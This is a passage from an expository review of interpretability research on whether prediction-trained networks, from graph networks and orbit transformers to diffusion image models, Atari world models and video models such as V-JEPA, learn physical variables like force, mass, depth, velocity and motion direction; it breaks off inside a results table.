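Cranmer and colleagues gave their networks every particle's mass. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, withheld the masses and used NASA's orbital data for the solar system. The data covered the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years.

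Each body had one adjustable number, *m*ᵢ, which training set along with the network's weights. The network computed an interaction for each pair of bodies and predicted

*a*ᵢ = (Σⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ) / *m*ᵢ, with *e*ᵢⱼ = −*e*ⱼᵢ.

Dividing by *m*ᵢ builds in Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. Making the two interactions in a pair equal and opposite builds in the third law. With both laws built in, the adjustable number can fit the data only if it acts as a mass. Suppose two isolated bodies attract each other, and one accelerates four times as much as the other. Because the interactions are equal in size, the first body's number must be a quarter of the second's, just as its mass is a quarter of the second's mass. The researchers fixed the Sun's number at 1 to set the scale.

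The learned masses differed from the true ones by 9.1% on average. Symbolic regression on the interactions then found Newton's law of gravitation, with the force proportional to both masses and to 1/*r*². When Lemos and colleagues replaced the interaction network with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months.

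The largest errors in mass were for bodies that hardly affect the others. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, because the gravitational force on it is proportional to its mass and acceleration is force divided by mass. Its orbit therefore reveals the masses of the bodies pulling on it, but not its own. Mercury and Venus have no moons whose motion would reveal their masses. This fits the rule from computational mechanics that training favours a distinction only if it affects a prediction.

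Lemos and colleagues say they could recover the law only because they built in assumptions, particularly Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. The two studies divide the work between design and data as follows:

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What training found |
|---|---|---|
| Cranmer and colleagues | Masses and charges, messages between pairs, addition of messages, a limit on message size | How the force depends on distance, mass and charge |
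| Lemos and colleagues | Interactions between pairs, addition, equal and opposite interactions, one constant per body to divide by, randomly rotated training data | How the force depends on distance and mass, and the masses themselves |

In both studies, the researchers therefore knew where in the network to look. The mass in the second study is an adjustable constant rather than an activation, so it stays the same for every input.

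### A transformer that predicts orbits

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2025 had no such place for force or mass. They used data from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained the network, which has 109 million weights, to predict the next bin. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps.

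To find out whether the network organised orbits by Newton's variables, Vafa and colleagues tested its inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to extend from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and the target in each dataset was a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for new inputs.

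If the network relies on the state, two inputs with similar states should get similar predictions from nearly every copy, whatever that copy learned to output. Let *m*_D(*x*) be the prediction for input *x* by the copy trained on dataset *D*. The similarity between inputs *x* and *x*′ is

*I*(*x*, *x*′) = −average over *D* of (*m*_D(*x*) − *m*_D(*x*′))².

Vafa and colleagues compared these values with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The two sets of values agreed poorly. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

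For worlds with a finite number of states, the test uses random labels of 0 or 1 and produces two scores. One measures whether inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and the other measures whether inputs with different states get different predictions. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative network scores 0. For an agent moving along a line with five positions, a transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.782 and 0.921. In Othello, training a transformer to predict moves lowered its first score only slightly, from 0.708 to 0.703, but lowered its second from 0.843 to 0.624.

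The Othello result shows a limit of the test. Other researchers have read the board from similar networks, and when they edited this internal board, the moves changed as expected. A low score therefore shows that a network doesn't readily use a variable when it learns a new task from a few examples, but the network may still use that variable for its original task.

Vafa and colleagues also tested force directly by training the network further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, although the oracle predicted them well from the same number of examples. They then trained it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of systems. Each sample gave a different law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which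 doesn't involve distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time. These results indicate that no simple law described the network's predictions. They don't mean that the network computes cosines, because the search had only a few operations to combine.

In most of these simulations, the planets did not pull on one another and the sun barely moved, so a planet's mass left almost no trace in the training data. The oracle received the mass directly, which may have made the test of force size unfair, but networks also did poorly in two tests without this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the network still did poorly. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions, and found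 a similarly poor bias and another wrong law.

### When a transformer represents ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that the failure came from how the network received its data and how much of the past it could use. The network has a separate list of 768 learned numbers for each of 7,000 bins. These numbers start out random, so the network initially has no information about which bins are next to each other. In Vafa and colleagues' released network, the best linear reading of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network could not reliably compute distances, and therefore forces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and must have recovered them accurately in some form.

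In smaller experiments on sine waves, fewer bins or more data improved this reading of the coordinate. The unexplained share of variation followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 *D*^(−1.15) *V*^(1.33),

where *D* is the amount of data and *V* is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

Liu and colleagues next removed the bins and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. The cause seems to be that errors accumulate over a long prediction, so a planet could fall into the sun or fly away. Adding a moderate amount of noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this. With the best noise level, the network predicted orbits more accurately than networks with bins did, at every amount of data tested.

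The network still did not represent force precisely. That changed when the researchers shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. They trained networks on single planets orbiting a fixed sun and fitted linear probes for the force and for the shape of the orbit. The table gives the approximate R² at the best layer:

| Probed quantities | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
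|---|---|---|
| Size and components of the force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Length, width and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the context grew from 2 to 100 positions, the networks' activations gradually matched the ellipse better and the force less well. The networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately despite their less precise force variables, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out small errors.

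Simple arithmetic helps explain the effect of a short context. For a small time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a* Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term bends it toward the sun. A network given only two positions has to compute something close to that last term, in which the acceleration *a* is the force divided by the planet's mass. In these simulations Δ*t* was 0.2, so for a circular orbit of radius 1 the last term is about 0.04 per step. The approximation is poor when a planet passes close to the sun, where the force changes quickly.

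The same equation makes the probe result less surprising. Force is roughly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the predicted one, so a linear probe could compute it from activations that encode all three. The sun's pull also had the same strength in every simulation, so force was a fixed function of position and the network never had to infer a mass. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, with no untrained baseline and no edits to the activations. Their results show that context length changes which quantities are easy to read from the activations, but they don't show that the network uses those quantities.

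The comparison between contexts is still informative because the short-context network had enough information to compute the ellipse, yet its activations matched force better. Two exact positions determine the whole ellipse, since the sun's pull is always the same. The ellipse, together with the planet's current place on it and direction of travel, gives the same information as position and velocity. Unlike a cyclone, it is therefore not a coarse summary, and the long-context network may have encoded the state in another form without discarding detail.

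### Contact and hidden objects

In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained three types of network (a recurrent network, a small transformer, and a network that carries a compact state from step to step) on simulated scenes with two objects. The scenes showed free motion, a collision, or one object temporarily hidden from view. Each network received eight frames of object data and predicted the next eight, without labels for these events. Their prediction errors were 30% to 73% of those from assuming constant velocity.

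A probe then identified the type of scene perfectly in every network, but this is weak evidence of a learned variable. The networks in this test received only positions and velocities, which don't indicate whether an object is visible. The probe could still recognise the scenes with hidden objects, so the simulator probably made objects move differently in them.

Interventions gave better evidence. Liu and Chen found directions in the activations associated with contact and with object permanence, the tracking of an object while it is out of sight. They removed each direction and measured the rise in prediction error in the relevant frames. They compared this with the rise after removing a random direction, a random set of directions, or a direction found with shuffled labels:

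| Direction removed | Rise in error | Extra rise over a random direction | Over a random set | Over shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, during collisions | 0.00317 | 0.00182 | 0.00140 | 0.00194 |
| Object permanence, while hidden | 0.00711 | −0.00134 | 0.00229 | 0.00589 |

Removing the contact direction raised the error more than any of the controls did, so predictions of collisions depend on that direction or on something closely related. Removing the object-permanence direction raised the error more in absolute terms than removing the contact direction did, but removing a random direction raised it even more, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks rely on the object-permanence direction in particular. The study also used object data instead of images, so the networks did not have to discover the objects themselves.

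### What makes a law quantity appear

The force variables were clearest when the network had to pass information about motion through a narrow channel. In the graph networks, this channel was a short message that had to add up correctly with other messages, and in the orbit transformer it was a context of two positions. The pattern was similar in Brodjian and colleagues' image networks, where editing positions worked when the network had to prepare for any viewpoint in a single step. The quantity must also be recoverable from the data, as the errors for Mercury and Venus show.

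Designing a network to handle a quantity from a physical law separately can help it generalise, but only if the design's assumption about that quantity is correct. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) describes a model that handles the strength of gravity, *G*, separately from the rest of the calculation. The model correctly predicted the effects of repulsive gravity without training on any examples of it. A transformer did not, while a network that didn't handle *G* separately succeeded after training on both attractive and repulsive gravity. The researchers then changed the simulated law so that force depended on *G*², which is the same for positive and negative *G*. The model fitted its ordinary data as well as before but wrongly predicted that a negative *G* would reverse the force, and ordinary tests did not reveal the error.

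Less specialised networks may also form quantities used in physical laws. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a language model that forecast physical systems from examples in its prompt, and found features in the model that track energy. But language models also train on text that includes explanations of physics, so this is weaker evidence about what networks learn from predicting positions alone.

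Force and mass are part of the low-level rule, not higher-level summaries. In the solar-system study, each planet was a single point from the start, so the network had no smaller parts to group together. The water simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues comes closer to the thought experiment. It represents each of thousands of particles with a list of numbers and passes messages only between nearby particles. After several rounds, a particle's numbers could summarise its neighbourhood, but the network has no separate place to represent a wave or a splash, and it predicts the water's motion without one.

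## Depth, objects and game state in networks trained on pixels

A photograph records only the colour of each pixel. An object in it is a group of pixels, so a variable for an object is a coarse summary of the image. Depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows, is a hidden state because it affects the image but isn't recorded in it. Researchers have looked for both kinds of variable in networks that generate still images and in networks that simulate video games.

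### Depth and foreground in an image generator

Stable Diffusion, a public program that turns a written prompt into a picture, is a latent diffusion model. Its compressor turns a 512-by-512 image into a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each point. During training, a program adds random noise to the compressed version of a real image, and the diffusion network learns to predict that noise from the noisy grid and the image's caption. Subtracting the noise gives the clean grid, so predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image. To make a new picture, the diffusion network starts from a grid of pure noise and removes some of the noise at each step, and the compressor turns the finished grid back into pixels.

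Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for a representation of depth in a version of Stable Diffusion trained without depth data. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing corrupted and unsuitable ones. Generated pictures have no true depth, so the labels came from TRACER, a network that outlines the most prominent object, and MiDaS, a network that estimates relative depth from a single image. The researchers trained linear probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

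They scored the foreground probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas divided by the sum of their sizes. If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 85, the score is 170 / 200 = 0.85. They scored the depth probe with root-mean-square error, where lower is better.

| Activations probed | Foreground, step 5 | Foreground, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
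|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Compressor | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Untrained diffusion network (best layer) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

The compressor is the closest thing here to a raw-input baseline. By the last step, a probe could read much of the foreground from it, so the diffusion network's high score at that point is weak evidence. The early steps are more informative because the diffusion network's activations already contained the outline and a rough depth map at step 5, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. In a picture of a hotel room, MiDaS could not estimate depth from the partly finished image until step 11. That comparison somewhat favors the diffusion network, since MiDaS was not trained on noisy images and doesn't receive the prompt.

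To test whether the diffusion network uses the outline, Chen and colleagues shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They then used gradient steering to make the probe's output match the shifted outline, editing only the first five steps and leaving the prompt and starting noise unchanged. TRACER then outlined the main object in the new picture. Over about 1,850 edits, the median overlap with the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. Similar edits to depth during the first three steps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. In a few hand-made examples, the researchers inserted a second object into the depth map, and a matching object appeared in the picture. It looked further away when they increased its depth.

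These baselines involve no edit, so they don't show what a random edit of the same size would do. But a random edit would be unlikely to move an object to a place chosen in advance, so the results are good evidence that the picture depends on these variables.

Later work with sparse autoencoders also found that the network settles the layout early. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the start, middle and end of a 50-step generation process. They labelled each feature by the objects that appeared where it was active. The features active in the first step were enough to predict roughly where objects would end up. At the start, strengthening the "apple" features in one quarter of the grid and suppressing them elsewhere put the apples in that quarter. In the middle, edits could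 change the style but not the layout, and at the end they changed only fine texture.

The captions make the evidence about objects harder to interpret, because a prompt such as "an apple in a basket" supplies the category, and the network may not have had to discover it from pixels. Depth is better evidence, because captions rarely include the distance to each part of a scene.

### Ball and paddle in simulated video games

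Some networks learn to simulate a video game so that another program, called an agent, can practise inside the simulation. Researchers call such a simulator a "world model", whatever its activations contain. Two examples are IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*) and DIAMOND (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*). Both learn to simulate Atari games from about two hours of the agent's own play.

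IRIS first compresses each 64-by-64 frame into a few symbols from a learned vocabulary. A transformer then predicts the next frame's symbols from those of past frames and the player's actions. It also predicts the points the player earns and whether the game ends. DIAMOND, which is closer to pure low-level prediction, uses a diffusion network to generate the next frame from recent frames and actions, and a separate network to predict points and endings. In both systems, the agent chooses its actions to earn points, so the score still influences which frames appear in the training data.

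*What Do World Models Learn in RL* (Zhang, 2026) probed both networks on Pong and Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The true positions came from the Atari's memory. The table gives the Breakout results as the R² of linear probes at the best layer. A negative R² means the probe did worse than always guessing the average.

| Activations probed | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
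|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Decoding the paddle's position and the game score from the network is not evidence of learning, because a linear probe can also read them from the raw pixels. The paddle always moves along the same strip of the screen, so a weighted sum of the pixels there gives its position. The ball is a more informative test, because the probe on raw pixels failed completely. That failure may be partly due to overfitting, since each colour frame contains 12,288 numbers and the probe had only 10,000 frames to learn from. The untrained network is also an odd baseline. Probes on it scored about −1.2 even for the paddle and the game score, so it seems to have been a poor input for probes in general.

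In Breakout, nonlinear probes raised the score for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 for both IRIS and DIAMOND but hardly improved the score for its vertical position, which reached at most 0.63. In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Both networks therefore encode the ball's position almost linearly at their best layers, though the probes could not read its height accurately from either network in Breakout.

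In IRIS, most of this information comes from the compressor, which trains only to reproduce single frames. A probe on the compressor read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. DIAMOND has no separate compressor. Its network shrinks the image in stages to a narrow middle layer and then enlarges it again. Linear probes did worse than guessing in the first stages and best in the middle, so the network itself seems to extract the position. Probe scores for DIAMOND were nearly the same as for IRIS, although DIAMOND doesn't predict points, which suggests that a network can learn to locate the ball without predicting them.

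Zhang then edited the activations in the fifth layer of IRIS by adding α times a probe's direction, and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next frame's symbols changed. The correlation between the size of α and the size of the change was at least 0.96 for every variable. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses the variables, but the test is too weak to show that, because a larger edit in almost any direction will usually change the output more. The test also doesn't measure what changed, so the correlation would be just as high if the ball vanished or the bricks changed colour. Brodjian and colleagues used a stricter test, scoring their edits against the correct next image, and found that edits along position probes in Rayworld mostly failed.

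At the same edit size, edits along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as edits along the ball directions. The effect of an edit therefore depends on its direction, but the study didn't test random directions, so it isn't clear whether the ball directions matter more than arbitrary ones.

Zhang also examined IRIS's 40 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from other items in the sequence. The four most selective heads each drew mainly on a different region of the screen. Predictions were disrupted most by replacing the symbol for the region that shows the score and some of the bricks, which changed about half of the predicted symbols. This shows that the heads specialise by place, but not that they track objects such as the ball, which can be anywhere on the screen.

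All the variables in this study are visible on the screen. Games also have hidden variables, such as an opponent's remaining health, which can determine whether the same blow kills or only wounds. *From Pixels to States* (2026), a review of simulators of this kind, considers internal states learned from visual prediction unreliable in such cases.

### Position without velocity

Velocity is a simpler example of something a single frame doesn't show. A ball moving left and a ball moving right can look identical at one moment. To predict where the ball will go, a network must compare frames or carry information forward from earlier ones.

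In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested how well three networks represent position and velocity in simulations of a pendulum, a two-jointed arm, and a cart with a hinged pole that a controller must swing upright. All three networks receive actions, and each predicts how its own internal representation will change. All but LeWM also learn to predict rewards. Only DreamerV3 also reconstructs the image, so the other two, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, are not examples of low-level prediction in the strict sense.

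The researchers used nonlinear probes to predict each coordinate from the networks' activations, then divided each probe's error by the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. The control can learn little more than the targets' typical values, so a ratio of 100% means the probe does roughly no better than guessing. Unlike a control task that uses the network's activations, this control doesn't test how much the probe itself computes.

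Position errors were mostly between 0% and 7%, whether the networks trained on images or directly on the true state. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%, and were much larger for networks trained on images. To find out whether missing information was the cause, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new networks on the cart and pole with the true velocities added to the image input:

| Network | Training targets | Velocity error, images | Images plus true velocity | True state |
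|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Image, reward, own next representation | 9.5% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | Reward, own next representation | 11.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| LeWM | Own next representation | 10.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three frames at a time. With only one frame and no added velocity, their velocity errors rose to about 130%, worse than the control. Adding velocities also made their predictions more accurate. For predictions ten steps ahead, it raised the R² between TD-MPC2's predicted representation and the one computed from the real images from 0.30 to 0.81. DreamerV3's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.38, possibly because it received the velocities while processing images but not while predicting ahead.

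A second experiment shows that giving LeWM the full state of the cart and pole isn't always enough for control. The researchers first passed the state through a fixed, reversible function that scrambled it without losing information. A controller using LeWM's predictions could still swing the pole upright after one layer of scrambling, but not after two or three.

Prediction in these simulations depends on velocity, so computational mechanics implies that a perfect predictor must keep track of it. These networks predicted imperfectly and stored velocity only roughly. TD-MPC2, when trained on images, still controlled the cart and pole well despite its poor predictions. But when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that predict rewards and choose actions, and picked actions by searching over its predictions instead, its total reward fell from about 900 to about 400. Those parts had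 been compensating for the inaccurate simulation.

### Does a network need to receive objects?

In 2022 researchers had good reason to doubt that networks would learn about objects from pixels alone. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, 2022) built a network called PLATO that received each video frame already divided into objects, along with the information needed to match each object from one frame to the next. PLATO compressed each object into 16 numbers and learned to predict those numbers for the next frame. A comparison network compressed the whole frame into a single list of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO's eight object slots. Both networks trained on 300,000 simulated videos.

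The test came from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. For a network, the researchers defined surprise as the total error of its pixel predictions. In one pair of videos, a ball rolls behind two pillars. In the possible version it appears in the gap between them, and in the impossible version it skips the gap. Piloto and colleagues made the impossible videos by joining halves of possible ones at a shared frame, so that no single frame or pair of neighbouring frames would give the answer away. The table gives how often surprise was higher for the impossible videos, where chance is 50%:

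| Principle violated | PLATO | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Objects follow continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction unless something deflects them | 73% | 69% |
| Objects do not vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The comparison network was at chance on three of the five principles, and its results on the other two varied widely between training runs. It did no better than PLATO overall, although the part that predicts motion had about four million more adjustable weights than PLATO's. PLATO performed well above chance after training on only 50,000 videos, or about 28 hours of footage. Piloto and colleagues concluded that learning these principles depends critically on representing objects.

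The paper's own caveats weaken this as evidence about what pixel prediction can produce. PLATO did not have to find the objects itself. In preliminary experiments, the gap between the two kinds of network was considerably smaller when the training videos resembled the test videos. The comparison network may therefore have formed some variables for objects that failed to carry over to new kinds of events, but prediction errors alone can't show whether it did.

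In *Next state prediction gives rise to entangled, yet compositional representations of objects*, Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024) trained networks with and without separate slots for objects on five sets of simulated videos. They then showed each network pairs of frames in which only one object had changed, and used a linear classifier to identify that object from how much each activation changed. For the best networks without slots, the classifier was right almost 100% of the time in the simplest scenes and about 70% in harder ones, and its accuracy improved when the networks were trained on more data. For untrained networks, it did only slightly better than chance.

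The activations that represented different objects overlapped. For example, moving a cube might change two activations by 1 and 3, while moving a ball might change them by 3 and 1. Both activations respond to both objects, but a linear classifier can still easily tell which object moved. This overlap may be useful because the network can encode the same movement similarly for different objects.

Much of the networks' success at separating objects came from training on change over time. The best networks learned to predict their own representation of the next frame. When the researchers trained a similar network on single frames, the classifier's accuracy fell nearly to chance. Among networks that output pixels, those trained to predict the next frame also separated objects better than those trained to reproduce the current one. In the more realistic scenes, however, the networks trained on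 the current frame produced new images more accurately, so image accuracy was a poor guide to whether a network had separated the objects.

Object slots are therefore not necessary, despite what the 2022 comparison suggested. Raw pixels still seem to be a less effective target than learned representations. On two of the simpler video sets, the networks that output pixels separated objects less well than those that predicted only representations. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in larger video networks. A network predicting its own representations detected 98% of impossible videos on one test, while one predicting pixels stayed close to chance.

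## Physical variables in video models

Ordinary video shows objects that roll, fall, collide and pass behind one another. Researchers have tested whether networks trained on such video contain variables for speed, direction or gravity, and whether they distinguish events that obey physics from events that don't. The results depend on what the network learned to predict and how much of the video it receives during the test.

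### Three training targets

VideoMAE learns by predicting the missing pixels in a video clip. During training, each clip is divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames, and most of the patches are hidden. This is low-level prediction, although the hidden patches can come from anywhere in the clip, not only from later frames.

V-JEPA does a similar exercise with a different target. An encoder *f* turns the visible part of the clip into activations, and a predictor *p* uses these to estimate the activations that belong to the hidden part. A second encoder *f*′, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, supplies the correct answers. Training minimises

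error = |*p*(*f*(visible part)) − *f*′(hidden part)|,

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the flutter of individual leaves. V-JEPA therefore shows what a network can learn from unlabeled video, but it isn't an example of low-level prediction, because its target is partly its own creation.

Most video generators are diffusion networks. They work like Stable Diffusion, but remove noise from a compressed version of a whole clip instead of a single picture. Many take a first frame and a written prompt, and produce a video that continues from that frame. They are trained to recover the compressed form of recorded video, so their training is close to low-level prediction, with some help from captions.

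### Surprise at impossible videos

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA and the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 with pairs of possible and impossible videos, as Piloto and colleagues had done with PLATO. They measured surprise as the error above, with past frames visible and future frames hidden. Chance accuracy is again 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects may vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. It scored 66% on GRASP, which covers ten physical properties in simulation, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2 scored only marginally above untrained networks. The table compares five training runs of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks:

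| Property and test | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects do not vanish, IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects follow continuous paths, IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape, IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support, GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects fall, GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects do not change their motion without cause, GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

V-JEPA showed no significant gain on GRASP's tests of collisions, constant colour, or whether solid objects can pass through each other. It did best on properties of single objects and poorly on interactions between objects. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too rare in the training videos, and that the network's clips of three or four seconds are too short for some of the tests.

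The amount of training video had little effect. A V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the score by only about 5 points. Garrido and colleagues therefore attribute the result to the learned target rather than to the details of the prediction task.

VideoMAEv2's poor score is harder to interpret, because it trained on different data from V-JEPA and because pixel error is an imprecise measure of what a network represents. In a frame of 224 by 224 pixels, a ball 20 pixels wide covers less than 1% of the area. If the ball vanishes, the resulting error can easily be obscured by errors in texture and lighting. Garrido and colleagues say that their results don't show that pixel predictors can't learn intuitive physics. A probe can test whether a network represents the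 ball without relying on pixel error.

### A jump a third of the way through the network

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to every layer of VideoMAE-v2 and V-JEPA 2 (a later version of V-JEPA). The first probes classified IntPhys videos as physically possible or impossible. Each possible video is matched with an impossible one that differs only at one point in time, so colour and texture can't be used to tell them apart.

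In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to 50%. About a third of the way through the layers, it rose sharply to between 85% and 95%. This jump occurred at the same relative depth in all three sizes of the network, and Joseph and colleagues call that depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and declined toward the output.

The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not do so reliably. Training on pixel prediction can therefore produce internal representations from which a probe can distinguish possible from impossible events, even though surprise scores had barely separated them. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labeled examples, while surprise scores require none.

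Probes that counted objects, classified still images or identified the activity in a video improved across the layers without the jump, but a probe that detected shuffled frames did show it. The jump seems to occur in tasks that depend on whether a sequence is coherent over time.

To find out which quantities appear at this depth, Joseph and colleagues simulated 392 short clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

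Speed may be easier because a fast ball changes more of the picture between frames, whichever way it moves. The early layers contained some information about direction, but it was tied to particular parts of the frame. A probe trained on one half of the frame did not work well on the other half until the jump. After the jump, single patches carried enough information to determine the direction.

### How the network encodes direction

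Many units in these layers respond most strongly to one direction of motion and less as the ball's path turns away from it. Joseph and colleagues described each unit by

activity = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ,

where θ is the direction and the three β values belong to the unit. The units' preferred directions cover the whole circle. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the part of the primate brain that processes motion.

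For example, suppose two units have preferred directions of 0° and 90°, and each unit's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the ball's direction. For a ball moving at 60°, the activities are 0.50 and 0.87. The first value alone would also fit a ball moving at 300°, but the two together fit only 60°. Each unit's activity is also nearly the same at 359° and 1°, which are almost the same direction, whereas a single number running from 0 to 360 would put them far apart.

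Two numbers are enough in principle to represent the ball's direction, but V-JEPA 2 spreads it across many more features. Joseph and colleagues tested this by repeatedly deleting features, as in amnesic probing, until the direction could no longer be read. They had to remove about 40 to 50 features at the depth of the jump and up to 80 near the output. For the possible-or-impossible judgment, they had to remove about 20. Many of the removed features may carry copies of the same information, so these counts measure how widely the network spreads a variable, not how complicated the variable is.

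Editing the direction also required many dimensions. The researchers changed the activations so that every ball should appear to move at 90°, then measured the direction with a separate probe fitted to other videos. Before the edit, this probe's readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Edits based on one to five probes left an error above 50°, but edits based on 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°.

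Using a separate probe makes this a better test than using the same probe twice. But the experiment doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 would predict a different future for the ball, because Joseph and colleagues did not measure the network's own predictions after the edit. In the Rayworld experiments, edits could change a probe's reading perfectly without changing the predicted image.

### Why Joseph and colleagues reject a physics engine

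A physics engine is a program that stores a few quantities for each object, such as position and velocity, and updates them by rules. Video games use such programs, and some psychologists think people predict everyday events with something similar. Others think people rely on separate rules of thumb for different situations. Joseph and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 with five things one might expect from a physics engine:

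| Expectation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Acceleration is computed from velocity | Both become readable at the same stage |
| Velocity is stored as horizontal and vertical parts | Speed and direction are the more natural division |
| Different judgments use the same motion variables | Direction and the possible-or-impossible judgment barely overlap |
| Each variable takes up few dimensions | Direction takes up dozens |
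| Each object's motion has its own place | Direction is readable from patches across the frame |

They conclude that the networks use spread-out representations specific to each task, closer to rules of thumb than to an engine.

The overlap result comes from comparing the sets of directions the probes used. In one layer of the smallest V-JEPA 2, the probes for motion direction covered 136 of 1,024 dimensions. A random set of that size would capture 13.3% of any other set on average. The motion-direction set captured 12.9% of the set for the possible-or-impossible judgment, so the overlap was no greater than chance.

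This is weaker evidence against a shared motion variable than it seems. The result of a calculation can occupy different dimensions from its inputs. For example, a program could use an object's position and velocity to check whether the object had jumped, then store the answer separately. Also, many IntPhys judgments may not need direction at all, because a ball vanishing or turning into a cube is impossible whichever way the ball is moving.

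The finding about acceleration has a simpler explanation too. In the clips of accelerating balls, every ball started from rest and moved for the same time. The distance it covered was ½*at*², where *a* is the acceleration and *t* the time, so distance was proportional to acceleration. A probe could therefore read acceleration from distance without using velocity.

Another experiment found a mechanism that the two abilities share. At the depth of the jump, some attention heads gather information mainly from patches that are close together in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers only and measured the effect on three tasks:

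| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Possible or impossible | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
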